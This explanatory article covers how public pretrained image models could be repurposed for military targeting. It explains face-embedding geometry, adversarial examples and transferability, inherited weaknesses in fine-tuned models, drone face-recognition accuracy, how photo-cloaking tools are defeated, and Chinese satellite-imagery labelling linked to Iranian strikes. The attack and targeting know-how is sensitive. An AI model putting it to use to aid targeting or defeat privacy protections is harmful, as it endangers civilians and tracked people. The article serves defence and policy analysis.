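# Exploiting the latent spaces of large pretrained models for military targeting, and how to defend against it

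## What is a latent space, and what was the 2019 warning about?

Many AI systems start from a pretrained model, a neural network that a company or university has trained on a large, general dataset and that others adapt to their own tasks. Anyone can download many of these models. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, warned that hostile actors could exploit them for military ends. They called this danger "offline latent space hacking" and gave the example of a terrorist organisation that turns a facial recognition model into a targeting system for exploding drones. A model's latent space is the set of all numerical descriptions it can give to its inputs. What an outsider can do with a public model depends largely on how that space is arranged.

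### From a photograph to a list of numbers

In face recognition, for example, comparing pixels is of little use because two photographs of one person can differ in almost every pixel if the light, pose and camera change. A face recognition system instead passes each photograph through an encoder, the part of the model that turns an input into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) examined four specialised face models, which all give 512 numbers for each photograph, and several general-purpose image models, which give between 256 and 1,408.

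An embedding is a list of numbers that specifies a point, as coordinates do on a map, but in hundreds of dimensions instead of two. An encoder's latent space is the set of all points it can produce. A well-trained encoder puts inputs close together if they are alike in the ways that mattered during training. The space is called "latent", or hidden, because the numbers have no labels such as "width of nose" and a user ordinarily sees only the system's final answer.

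To decide whether two photographs show the same person, the system checks whether their embeddings point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). If every embedding has length 1, the calculation takes only multiplication and addition. Suppose an encoder gave two numbers per photograph instead of 512, with these results:

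- photograph A: (0.6, 0.8)
- photograph B: (0.8, 0.6)
- photograph C: (−0.8, 0.6)

Each embedding has length 1, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The similarity score for A and B is (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.96, which puts them about 16 degrees apart. The score for A and C is (0.6 × −0.8) + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0, which puts them at a right angle. The system then compares each score with a threshold. *ScoreShield* (2026), a paper on protecting such scores, describes checking one face against another in this way. With a threshold of 0.9, A and B match, but A and C do not.

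Operators choose the threshold according to which errors they can tolerate, since a low one lets strangers through and a high one rejects the right person in a bad photograph. *Position* (Marshalkin, 2026) cites US federal identity-checking guidelines, which allow at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons between different people and recommend that the system miss fewer than 5% of true pairs. The best face recognition models miss under 1% at that false match rate.

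Training produces this geometry. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that researchers still use as a baseline. Each person in the training data has a reference direction in the latent space. The method scales every embedding to a fixed length, so that only its angle θ to the reference direction matters. It then scores how well a photograph fits its own person by cos(θ + m) instead of cos θ, where the margin m is 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The margin lowers the score, so a photograph scores well only if its embedding lies well inside its own person's region. During training, the typical angle to the correct direction fell from about 90 degrees to about 30. Deng and colleagues then discarded the reference directions and kept the encoder, which also works on people who were not in the training data.

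An embedding is useful for a task only if it holds information relevant to that task, and models differ a good deal in what their embeddings hold. Marshalkin tested 14 models on three sets of face pairs and found that encoders trained to estimate age could not usefully tell people apart. They still did poorly on the harder sets after extra training on top of their embeddings with identity labels. (Marshalkin works for a company that develops an age estimator, so he has an interest in this finding.) General-purpose encoders can do much better. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) tested 41 public models of images and text without tuning any of them for faces. On a standard collection of news photographs, the best recognised 96.77% of true pairs while accepting 1% of false ones. That collection is the easiest of the common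 tests, and a 1% false match rate is a hundred times the federal limit, so the results don't show that these models are accurate enough for border control. They do show that an encoder can learn to tell faces apart even if its makers did not intend it to.

Separately trained encoders arrange their spaces in similar ways. When Rubab and colleagues searched for faces by comparing one face model's embeddings directly with another's, the right person came first in 0.57% of searches. They then used some of the people in the collection to compute a rotation that aligned the two spaces. When they tested it on the other people, the right person came first in 98.53% of searches. The two spaces arranged people in much the same way but were oriented differently. The experiment used ordinary photographs, and it does not show whether two models also make the same errors.

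### Adapting a model, and fooling one

Reusing a model for a new task is called transfer learning. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), the Stanford University report that introduced the term "foundation models" for the largest pretrained models, describes the usual sequence. A developer first trains a model on a broad task, often one that needs no human labelling, such as predicting a missing word. The same developer or another then fine-tunes the model by training it further on the task of interest.

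Suppose a plant scientist wants to detect diseased leaves. The scientist downloads an image encoder, runs a few hundred labelled leaf photographs through it, and trains a small classifier to separate the embeddings of healthy leaves from those of diseased ones. Most of the original network stays unchanged. A small dataset and a modest computer may be enough because someone else has already done the expensive work of arranging the latent space.

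Since 2019, the share of a pretrained model that stays unchanged when it is adapted has grown. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) presented an image encoder from Meta with 7 billion weights, or adjustable numbers. With all its weights "frozen" (left unchanged) and a trained detection component on top, the encoder scored 66.1 out of 100 on a standard test of finding objects in photographs, ahead of specialised systems whose builders had fine-tuned the whole network. The same training method, applied to satellite images, produced another encoder that beat earlier ones in that field. A newcomer to a task therefore needs less skill and data than in 2019. Two downstream systems (systems built by adapting a pretrained model) may also now contain exactly the same encoder.

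That matters because small changes to an input can mislead an encoder. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified input that closely resembles the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines the attacker's problem as finding, among all changes δ of size at most ε to an image x, the one that makes the model's output for x + δ differ most from its output for x. In one example, an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a robin with 98.23% confidence. It gives a wrong label after each pixel is changed by at most 4 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, a change too small for a person to see.

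A tiny change to a photograph can move its embedding a long way in the latent space. If an attacker altered photograph A so that its embedding moved from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6), its similarity to B would fall from 0.96 to −0.28, and the system would no longer report a match. The alteration can also be physical and visible. NIST cites an attack in which researchers printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer escape recognition or pass for someone else.

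How hard such an input is to find depends on what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which change to the input will shift the output most. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the system's outputs. NIST also describes "gray-box" cases, including one in which the attacker knows how a system represents its inputs but not how the rest of it works. This may be the case when a downstream system has a public encoder and a secret final layer. An attacker without full access can also build an adversarial example on a fully visible model and try it on the target, because adversarial examples made against one model tend to fool others, a property called transferability.

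### The paper

Feldman and Dant worked at ASRC Federal, a US government contractor, and Massey at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. They asked how AI would enter the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, and predicted that this would eventually lead to always-on, fully automated weapons unless a treaty prevented it. Latent space hacking is one of four "opportunities and challenges" they list. The other three are building legal and ethical limits into training, keeping records that trace a system's actions to its inputs, and a lack of diversity among models.

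The passage is two short paragraphs long. It first calls for research into how an adversary might learn to exploit regions of a large model's latent space. It then warns that poorly supported groups may use commercial or academic models in the hope of high military impact for little money and effort, and gives the facial recognition example. The passage does not define "offline", which probably means that the adversary works on a downloaded copy, out of sight of whoever runs the eventual target. The passage's wording is also broader than the current research term "latent-space attack", which Guo and colleagues use for making adversarial examples by altering a model's internal representations instead of the pixels.

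The technical argument comes earlier in the paper, in its review of machine learning, and it has four steps:

1. Large models are few, and many are public, so an adversary who wants to save money can download one.
2. The adversary can then study it for inputs that make it respond wrongly.
3. Transfer learning changes only a small part of the network, so these weaknesses would probably survive whatever adaptation the model goes through.
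4. Any combat system built on a public model is therefore open to exploitation that its owners may not detect.

Feldman and colleagues cite no research for the third step, on which the conclusion rests, though they could cite a good deal for the existence of adversarial examples. They infer the third step from how transfer learning works. The inference is reasonable, but fine-tuning could in principle move the weak spots even when it changes few weights. They suggest that models developed in secure settings, on real and simulated data, may be significantly safer, though they accept that such models would cost more.

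The other remedy Feldman and colleagues propose is neuroevolution, the use of evolutionary algorithms to design networks. Such an algorithm makes random changes to a population of candidate networks, keeps those that perform best, and repeats. It would run in a simulated environment that scores each network's behaviour. Feldman and colleagues expect it to produce structures that an adversary cannot predict, and several different networks for the same problem, so that one can replace another that fails.

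The proposal is two sentences long, and its only support is a 1994 algorithm by Peter Angeline, Gregory Saunders and Jordan Pollack for constructing recurrent networks, which feed their own earlier output back in as input. By NIST's account, researchers found an effective way of making adversarial examples for neural networks in 2013, nearly two decades later. The 1994 work can show that evolution produces working networks, but it is not evidence about whether they withstand attack, and Feldman and colleagues offered no data on that. An unpredictable structure also gives limited protection, since a black-box attacker does not need to know the structure. NIST notes a history of defences that looked sound against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. It calls for tests against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

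Feldman and colleagues observe that because models are laborious to build, there is often a single "best" one for a given body of data, and everybody uses it. They call this a monoculture and a predictable single point of failure. They want armed forces to maintain several models for each task and to keep revising or rebuilding them, so that an adversary who captures a system and studies its model cannot count on the next system behaving the same way. They think industry and universities are unlikely to do this work because those communities reward raw performance over ruggedness.

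The paper is a position paper and tested none of this. It did not repurpose a model or measure whether any weakness survived, and its wording is suitably careful ("would likely", "may"). The authors thought it foolish for the United States not to study AI weapons while others were building them, but they closed by suggesting that regulation and prohibition may be a better answer than better networks, as with chemical and biological weapons. Much of the paper concerns the people who operate such systems, a subject that Feldman and Dant pursued in *War Elephants* (2024).

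### Repurposing and inherited weakness

"Latent space hacking" covers two dangers. The first is repurposing, in which an adversary adapts a civilian model to a military use that its makers did not intend, and relies on it to work. The second is inherited weakness, a flaw in a pretrained model that remains in the systems built on it. An adversary can exploit that flaw to make the model fail in someone else's system.

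Bommasani and colleagues, writing about AI security in general, list these as separate risks. They discuss repurposing under "function creep" and dual use, and the inherited flaw under "single points of failure", comparing a foundation model to a computer's operating system, which attackers prize because so much runs on it. One of their examples, OpenAI's image and text model CLIP, illustrates both risks. CLIP's documentation puts facial recognition out of scope, but the model still learned detailed facial features, and Bommasani and colleagues judge that people can certainly repurpose it to recognise faces. CLIP also responds to writing in a picture. When researchers stuck the word "iPod" on an apple, the model classified the apple as an iPod. A facial recognition system built on CLIP might keep that flaw, so that a person could evade it by wearing clothes with words on them.

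The 2019 passage uses repurposing as its example, but its remedy, evolved networks that an adversary cannot predict, addresses inherited weakness. A group that has already downloaded a facial recognition model can still use it, even if the opposing army runs networks of unusual design. Diverse sets of models and separate military models have the same limit, because they protect the defender's own systems but leave the public model as useful to a hostile group as before. Hindering repurposing requires making the public model harder to adapt or harder to get. Restricting access is the only measure that directly addresses both dangers, since each begins with a download in the 2019 paper's scenarios.

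A remedy for one danger can worsen the other. Bommasani and colleagues point out that adapted models inherit strengths as well as flaws, so a model trained to resist adversarial examples can pass that resistance on. This would help a military whose system is built on a public model, but also a group that had repurposed the same model for its drones. A group that relies on a public model also inherits its weaknesses, and a defender who has studied that model might be able to exploit them.

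The two dangers also require separate evidence. A demonstration that a civilian model can find a particular face from the air would not show whether a flaw survives fine-tuning, and a laboratory result on surviving flaws would not show that any armed group has the skill or the wish to adapt a model. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, restated both dangers for the commercial models that armed forces have since begun to adopt, and proposed a separate measure for each. They suggest that it may be necessary to insulate military systems from commercial models to protect against flaws that an enemy could exploit. They also want developers to remove personal data from training data to counter adversaries' use of the models for surveillance and targeting.

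## Could a facial recognition model serve as a targeting aid?

In targeting, a facial recognition model can only match a face to a name on a list. Aiming an exploding drone, as in the 2019 example, requires several other capabilities. The model would also have to work on aerial images, in which faces are small, blurred and seen at a steep angle. Accuracy falls sharply under those conditions, though it has been improving.

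### The tasks in targeting

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive feature made with the AI Now Institute, divides targeting into six stages: data gathering, surveillance, identification, selection, strike and damage assessment. It follows a fictional army that links a mobile phone to a 30-year-old man. Software gives him a risk score of seven out of ten based on his calls, his social media and data from facial recognition cameras, and the army treats anyone who scores seven or more as an enemy fighter. A drone then watches four people load trucks, and its software classes them as men of military age from their size and gait. Facial recognition is only one input to the man's score, and the drone does not use it. Airwars states that advanced armed forces already use the technology in the story.

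Researchers who work on aerial images draw finer distinctions. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance*, reviewed more than 150 papers and treated detection, identification and re-identification (finding the same person again in other footage) as separate problems with separate models. With the decision and the strike added, the division of labour looks like this:

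| Task | Question | What a face model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Is anyone there, and where? | Nothing, since a separate detector does this |
| Identifying | Who is it? | A match with a stored face, if the face is clear enough |
| Tracking | Is this the person from the earlier footage? | Some help, but clothing, build and movement matter more from the air |
| Deciding | Should this person be a target? | Nothing, since somebody has already chosen whose face to look for |
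| Striking | Can the weapon reach the person? | Nothing |

A face model is also easy to extend to new people, because this takes no retraining. *StyleAdv* (Le and Carlsson, 2024) describes the standard procedure. The operator keeps a set of embeddings of known people, called a gallery. The system compares the embedding of each new photograph with every one in the gallery and returns the closest person, or "unknown" if nobody is close enough.

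To add a person to the gallery, the operator runs one photograph through the encoder and stores the result. The model's weights do not need to change, because the encoder can already tell apart people who were not in its training data. With embeddings of 512 numbers, a gallery of 500 people contains 256,000 numbers, far fewer than the pixels in one phone photograph. The 2019 example involved adapting a model by transfer learning, so it is even easier than described. A safeguard that only hindered further training would not prevent it.

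The encoder needs retraining when the images differ in kind from those it was trained on. A gallery of passport photographs doesn't help if the encoder can't extract identifying features from a face that fills 20 pixels and is turned toward the ground.

### Faces at a distance and from above

The best facial recognition systems almost never fail when the photographs are good. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found in a 2024 NIST test of searches through large galleries.

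Facial recognition is harder on video of people who are not posing, but the gap has narrowed. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) tested 31 algorithms from 11 developers, reusing footage from a 2015 test. On 48 hours of video from a concourse, with 48,000 people in the gallery and a threshold that allowed ten false matches, the best 2015 algorithm missed 35% of the people it should have found, while the best 2024 algorithm missed 5%. On television footage of celebrities, who often have their heads turned away, the lowest miss rate fell from 62% to 20%.

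Hom and colleagues also tested long-range footage, again with 48,000 people in the gallery. Here they set the threshold so that 1% of searches for people outside the gallery would raise a false alarm. Some algorithms could recognise people at 300 metres even when moving air badly distorted the picture, but from 650 metres accuracy dropped sharply. The subjects were cooperative and the cameras were on the ground with specialised long lenses, so the 300-metre result is close to a best case for a camera on a small drone.

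Facial recognition is also harder from a height because of the camera's angle. *Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* (Aykac, Brogan and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers have mostly built their algorithms on pictures taken near eye level, and that a camera looking steeply down does not get the frontal view on which accuracy depends. Motion blur, air turbulence and low resolution reduce accuracy further. Aykac and colleagues work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which tests systems for a US intelligence programme called BRIAR. *BRIAR* (2025), a summary by IARPA, the agency that funds the programme, describes a 48-month effort to recognise people from 300 metres and more, through turbulence, and from watchtowers and drones. A rich state has thus spent four years on a capability that a poorly supported group has in the 2019 example.

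The most relevant numbers come from the programme's footage. The testers filmed volunteers in different clothes for the gallery and the field, so that software could not match them by clothing. NIST then ran four systems on clips from long distances, raised cameras and drones, with a single frontal photograph of each person in the gallery. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) reports that, at a 1% false-alarm rate, two commercial systems missed 53% and 66% of the people they should have found, and two research systems missed 54% and 32%. Michigan State University's FarSight did best, but its developers had trained it on the programme's footage of other people, so it might do worse elsewhere.

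FarSight combines the face with body shape and gait, and its developers tested the parts separately, with a different gallery. On clips in which the head was visible and at least 20 pixels high, the face model alone missed 57.1% of people and the full system missed 44.9%. On clips without a usable face, the figures were 82.5% and 69.3%. Of the three parts, the face identified people best on the first set of clips and gait did on the second. Aykac and colleagues tested five systems on long-range footage from cameras that were poorly set up for recognition, and most of the systems identified people better from the body alone than from the face alone. An attacker with only a public face model would not get the gains that come from combining all three. Face models are improving, however. An earlier version of FarSight's face model missed 69.7% of people on the same clips with visible heads.

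Accuracy does not fall steadily with distance. *FarSight* (2023), which describes that earlier version, reports that the face model scored 69% at close range, 91% at 400 metres and 73% from drones. Its developers attribute the rise to the cameras used at longer distances, which happened to resemble those that produced the training data. A model's accuracy at one distance is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy at another, and training on images from similar cameras can affect accuracy more than an extra 300 metres does.

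Nguyen and colleagues report much larger drops for models not adapted to aerial footage. VGGFace, a 2015 model, scored 99.13% on a standard set of news photographs. On drone video of 58 people, it scored 16.78% when they cooperated and 4.95% when the drone observed them covertly. A later system reached 61% and 46% on the same video, but only after someone carefully cropped the faces. According to the survey, face recognition probably loses more accuracy than any other task in the move from ground to air, and re-identification loses the least. One re-identification method fell from about 90% on the ground to 63% from the air. A drone can therefore keep following someone more easily than it can identify them.

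Raising a camera by even a few metres can make facial recognition less accurate. In *Non-frontal face recognition using GANs and memristor-based classifiers* (2026), average accuracy fell from 70% with the camera at 3 metres to 51% at 4 metres and 40% at 5 metres. Software that reconstructed a frontal view of the face before identifying it raised accuracy by up to 82% in relative terms. The test was small and rather artificial. According to *BirdsEye-RU* (2026), which reuses the same pictures, 11 people stood still with neutral expressions in front of a camera on a pole. The classifier was also an experimental low-power design, so the figures are better evidence of the effect of angle than of what the best software could achieve.

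Covering the face gives only limited protection against facial recognition. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, added digital masks to border-crossing photographs and compared them with uncovered application photographs. Without masks, the best algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of people, at a threshold that let through no more than one impostor in 100,000. With masks that hid about 70% of the face, they failed on about 5%. Other algorithms that did well on uncovered faces failed on 10% to 40%. Masking only one photograph usually reduced false matches slightly, but when both were masked, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many. Everyone in the study faced a camera at close range, and dark glasses were not tested. A mask would probably hide its wearer better from a drone, because the angle and blur already remove much of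 the information in the eyes and forehead.

### False matches in a crowd

A system that scans a crowd makes so many comparisons that even a tiny error rate produces many false matches. If N people pass the camera, the gallery holds M wanted people, and the system mistakenly matches two different people with probability f, the expected number of false matches is N × M × f.

If 20,000 people pass through a market and the gallery holds 500 wanted people, the system makes 10 million comparisons. At a false match rate of one in a million, it gives about 10 false matches. At one in 10,000, the most that US federal guidelines allow for checking a person's claimed identity, it gives about 1,000, and an innocent passer-by has about a 5% chance of matching at least one of the 500. That rate is acceptable at a passport gate, where the system compares each traveller with one photograph, but it is far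 too high for picking people out of a crowd.

NIST measures errors differently in its search tests. Its false-alarm rate is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return any match, however large the gallery is. At a rate of 1%, 20,000 passers-by would produce about 200 false alarms. For a gallery of 500, that is equivalent to a false match rate of roughly one in 50,000. At that setting, the four systems in the BRIAR test missed between 32% and 66% of the people in the gallery. If ten of the 500 wanted people were in the market, and the systems did as well there as in the test, the best one would find about seven of them and raise about 200 false alarms, so about 97% of its alarms would be false. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the ten.

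Mistakes on this scale have happened in shops. Hom and colleagues cite the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, where the Federal Trade Commission found that the system had produced thousands of false matches. Staff may follow a wrongly matched shopper or ask them to leave. If a false match led to a strike, it would kill an innocent person and might kill anyone nearby.

Human reviewers would catch some of the errors if they had enough time. The analyst in Airwars' story has three minutes to review the evidence on one man, and Airwars warns that such haste encourages people to defer to the software. At three minutes each, reviewing 200 alarms would take ten hours, and reviewing 1,000 would take 50 hours.

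The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, so these numbers should rule out automatic strikes based on a face match. A group that is indifferent to civilian deaths could lower the threshold, accepting more false matches in order to miss fewer of its intended victims. But each false match would still use up a drone, and with about 30 false matches for each correct one, the group would soon run out. A group willing to kill whoever is there does not need face recognition.

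False matches give much less protection to one prominent person. Checking 200 passers-by against a single stored face takes only 200 comparisons, so even at a false match rate of one in 10,000, the expected number of false matches is 0.02. The main technical obstacle to this kind of assassination attempt is the poor quality of faces in aerial pictures, and that obstacle has been shrinking.

### Wartime use

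Armed forces already use civilian face recognition, mostly to identify people at close range. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, confirmed that his country was using it to identify the bodies of Russian soldiers and was tracing their families (Reuters, *Ukraine uses facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers, minister says*, 2022). Reuters had earlier reported that the defence ministry was using Clearview AI, an American service that finds pictures on the web that match an uploaded face. Ukrainian officials reported more than 8,600 searches on dead or captured Russians, according to a Washington Post report cited by FindBiometrics, a trade news site.

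Ukraine's use of Clearview soon spread. TIME's *Ukraine’s ‘Secret Weapon’ Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company* reports that, by Clearview's count, Ukraine ran at least 350,000 searches in the first 20 months of the war. TIME interviewed Ukrainian officials and Clearview executives, and lists uses including detecting infiltrators at checkpoints, prosecuting collaborators and locating more than 190 abducted children.

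The main evidence from Gaza is a New York Times investigation, *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* (Frenkel, 2024). It opens with the arrest of the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha, whom soldiers called out of a crowd within minutes of his walking through a military checkpoint in November 2023. The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation treats the arrest as a mistake and adds that the army interrogated him for two days and allegedly beat him before returning him to Gaza.

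A legal analysis from West Point's Lieber Institute cites a November 2023 report by the UN's humanitarian office that displaced Palestinians had to undergo "what appears to be a facial recognition scan". It also cites whistleblowers who claimed that the system had flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants, which led to wrongful arrests. According to the New York Times, which the analysis also cites, the Israeli intelligence unit Unit 8200 used tools including Google Photos to pick faces out of crowds and "grainy drone footage".

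Google Photos is a consumer product for sorting family pictures, so the Gaza case is good evidence that a civilian face model can serve a military purpose without much adaptation. Unlike in the 2019 example, the user was a well-equipped army and the reported result was an arrest at a checkpoint. An arrest gives the army a chance to discover a mistake, as it eventually did with Abu Toha.

It is less clear how well facial recognition worked on drone footage. The Jerusalem Post reports that Corsight, the Israeli company whose software the army also used, claims to need less than half of a face, and that its president has advertised recognition from "extreme angles, even from drones". The NIST results on long-range and drone footage, with miss rates of a third to two-thirds, are a better guide than a seller's claims to what such software could do at the time.

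Terrill (2026), in *SOCOM begins fielding new battlefield biometrics system*, reported in May 2026 that US special operations forces had also begun to field a system that collects face scans, fingerprints, and iris and voice data. This too is a tool for soldiers who are close to the person being scanned.

Researchers have publicly demonstrated drones that use face recognition. Aykac and colleagues cite several such projects, including a 2019 conference paper by Sarath, Varghese and Pandya on a drone that uses it to track a person. The combination was therefore already in the open literature the year Feldman and colleagues gave their warning. These demonstrations show that the components work together, but measuring how often the drone would follow the wrong person requires a test like NIST's, with hundreds of strangers in the gallery.

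### Altering photographs

Services such as Clearview depend on photographs that people post online, so several research groups have built protective tools that alter a photograph before its owner posts it. The altered photograph is an adversarial example. It should look the same to a friend, but its embedding should lie far from those of the owner's other pictures.

Le and Carlsson describe two of the best-known tools for protecting photographs from face recognition. Fawkes adds small changes, or "cloaks", to a user's photographs. A face recognition model that later trains on them learns a distorted version of the user's face and should then fail to recognise an ordinary picture of them. Fawkes works best when users cloak most of the photographs they post. LowKey is a filter that greatly reduced the accuracy of Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial services in its developers' tests. Le and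 Carlsson rate both tools low for image quality and protection, though they were presenting a rival tool.

Newer tools use image generators to make changes that look natural. DiffProtect separates a photograph into a code for the person's general appearance and a code for fine detail, adjusts the first, and regenerates the picture. The result may differ from the original by a slight change of expression or lighting. According to The Debrief's *New DARPA-Funded AI Tool Can Defeat Modern Facial Recognition Systems*, DiffProtect fooled recognition systems over 24% more often than the leading alternatives in some tests, and also worked against the commercial services Face++ and Aliyun. Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *Adv-TGD*, altered faces so that a system would mistake them for a chosen other person, which succeeded 85.9% of the time on average against four face models.

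These success rates were measured against the models of the day, but a photograph may stay online for decades. A user cannot change the copies of an altered picture that others have already collected, and whoever holds those copies can wait for a better model and run them through it. An operator who doesn't want to wait can use the public protection tool to make altered photographs and train a model to recognize the faces in them. Evani Radiya-Dixit, Sanghyun Hong, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr raised this objection in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) and demonstrated both approaches against Fawkes and LowKey.

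DiffProtect came later, but the argument applies to any tool that permanently changes a picture, and DiffProtect's developers accept that its long-term effect depends on how recognition improves. In many existing uses, the people running a recognition system can update it after a picture has been altered, and they need only one successful match.

The protection is even weaker against a targeting system, because one unaltered photograph is enough to add a person to a gallery. That photograph could come from a friend's post, a newspaper or an identity card. At a checkpoint like those in Gaza, the army can take the picture itself.

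## Have hostile actors already repurposed civilian models for targeting?

Chinese military researchers have adapted a public American language model, but they made it into a chatbot that answers military questions. A Chinese company has used AI to label aircraft and air defences at American bases that Iran later attacked. Outsiders do not know which model the company uses or whether Iran relied on the labels. The closest match to the 2019 warning by Feldman and colleagues is the object-recognition software on drones in Ukraine, but that software belongs to armies, and the warning was about groups with little support.

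### MizarVision and the American bases

MizarVision, founded in Hangzhou, China, in 2021, analyses satellite images and posts some results on the social network Weibo. Asia Times reports that it owns no satellites. It buys pictures and runs them through software that finds and classifies military equipment. Hu Bo, who directs a Chinese research group that tracks US deployments, told the newsletter Pekingnology that he was "100% sure" the pictures posted before the war came from American and European satellites. A MizarVision representative said only that the company had both Western and Chinese suppliers. Two American operators, Vantor and Planet Labs, deny that MizarVision is a customer, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post story.

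The software for this job, called an object detector, draws a box around each object it finds in a picture and gives the box a label, such as "fighter aircraft", and a confidence score. Parked aircraft are much easier to recognise in satellite images than faces are through a drone's camera. In the sharpest commercial satellite images, each pixel covers about 0.3 metres of ground. An F-22 fighter, about 19 metres long, spans some 63 pixels and has a distinctive outline from above, while a person covers only about two pixels.

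Feldman and colleagues used a similar task to explain transfer learning, in which a developer adapts a self-driving car's vehicle-recognition model to recognise military aircraft. MizarVision may have adapted a model this way, but no public account identifies the model it uses. Asia Times calls the software proprietary, which could describe a network the company trained from scratch or a downloaded encoder with a new final layer. The case therefore shows that commercial AI can produce information useful for targeting, but it is not evidence that anyone adapted a public pretrained model.

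The posts themselves are well documented. In *US Intelligence Says Chinese Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran*, an exclusive for the Australian broadcaster ABC, Zwartz and Calderwood (2026) counted at least half a dozen MizarVision posts about Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia in the week before the war. A post on 24 February showed the positions of the base's Patriot air defence systems, and another on 27 February showed dozens of aircraft. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and less than 48 hours after the second post, Iran struck the base and fatally wounded an American service member. MizarVision kept posting during the war, including pictures of strike damage and of air defence batteries that had moved.

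### Did Iran use the labels?

A source in the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Zwartz and Calderwood that the Pentagon believed Iran's Revolutionary Guards were using the labelled images to help choose targets. A second US government source confirmed the classified assessment. The first source said the Guards were monitoring the posts and that Iran had later attacked the bases and specific equipment that the posts had identified.

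This is a serious claim from people with access to secret evidence, and outsiders can't check it. Part of it also reads as inference, since the source said the material "would have aided" Iran in ranking its targets. Other accounts are more cautious. The Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by To Vima, could not determine whether or how Iran was using Chinese imagery, or verify MizarVision's claims about its own tracking. An Asia Times opinion writer, though alarmed by the company, says public evidence has not resolved the question. NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* also found no confirmed evidence, but noted that Iran later hit several of the places in the posts, including Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar.

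The overlap between posts and strikes proves little, because both concentrated on the largest American bases. Iranian strikes damaged at least 20 US military sites in seven countries, and any Iranian planner would have had Al Udeid and Prince Sultan on a target list for years. A better test would be to compare strikes on mobile equipment. If Iran hit aircraft and batteries at positions shown in a recent post more often than similar equipment that no post had shown, the posts probably helped. That comparison would require exact strike times and positions, which the US military has reason to keep secret. Researchers would also need to check which posts were real, since DW found an X account impersonating MizarVision.

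Iran also had better sources than a company's Weibo page. The Washington Examiner's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases in Middle East* (2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation which found that the Revolutionary Guards acquired a Chinese-built satellite, TEE-01B, in 2024 and later used it to watch US bases before and after strikes. News organisations have reported that Russia also supplied Iran with intelligence, including satellite imagery.

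Iran hardly needed a satellite to find fixed buildings, because online maps labelled some of them. In *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*, an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, Vandermeersch (2026) found that Google Maps labelled the main headquarters and a gym at Camp Buehring in Kuwait, both of which Iranian strikes destroyed. Visitors had typed in the labels, so no AI was needed to produce them. Reviews of the gym also indicated when it was busiest. Experts told Vandermeersch that such details could have helped Iran, but that it would have had other intelligence as well.

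The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, makes the best case, based on the pattern of strikes. By March Iran was launching fewer weapons but aiming them more selectively, at radars, refuelling aircraft, satellite communications and command posts. The institute infers that Iran benefited from outside imagery and analysis. This is plausible, but TEE-01B or Russian help would explain the change equally well.

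The US State Department's May 2026 sanctions notice, *Disrupting Iran’s Overseas Military Procurement Networks*, lists MizarVision for having "published open-source images" of US military activity, but lists another company, The Earth Eye, for providing imagery to Iran. The legal ground for both is assistance to Iran, but the notice describes no delivery from MizarVision. China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* calls the accusation vague.

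Stronger evidence of harm emerged later, though it concerns images and includes no mention of labels. On 17 July an Iranian missile hit sleeping quarters at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan and killed three American soldiers. US officials told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese entities had supplied Iran with high-resolution images of the base before and after the attack, according to i24NEWS's *US links Chinese satellite imagery to Iranian strike that killed 3 troops* (2026). The officials called this the strongest evidence yet that Chinese support had cost American lives. They did not name the suppliers or accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement, and Chinese officials rejected the allegation.

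MizarVision's motives are also in dispute. Michael Dahm, a specialist on China's military who had not seen the US intelligence, told Zwartz and Calderwood that giving images away for months is bad business and suggests hidden funding. The Chinese government owns 5.5% of the company, a small stake by local standards. Advertising is a simpler explanation for the free images. Liu reports in *Chinese company that tracked US bombers over Iran wears sanctions with pride* that the company later put a screenshot of the sanctions notice in a recruitment advertisement.

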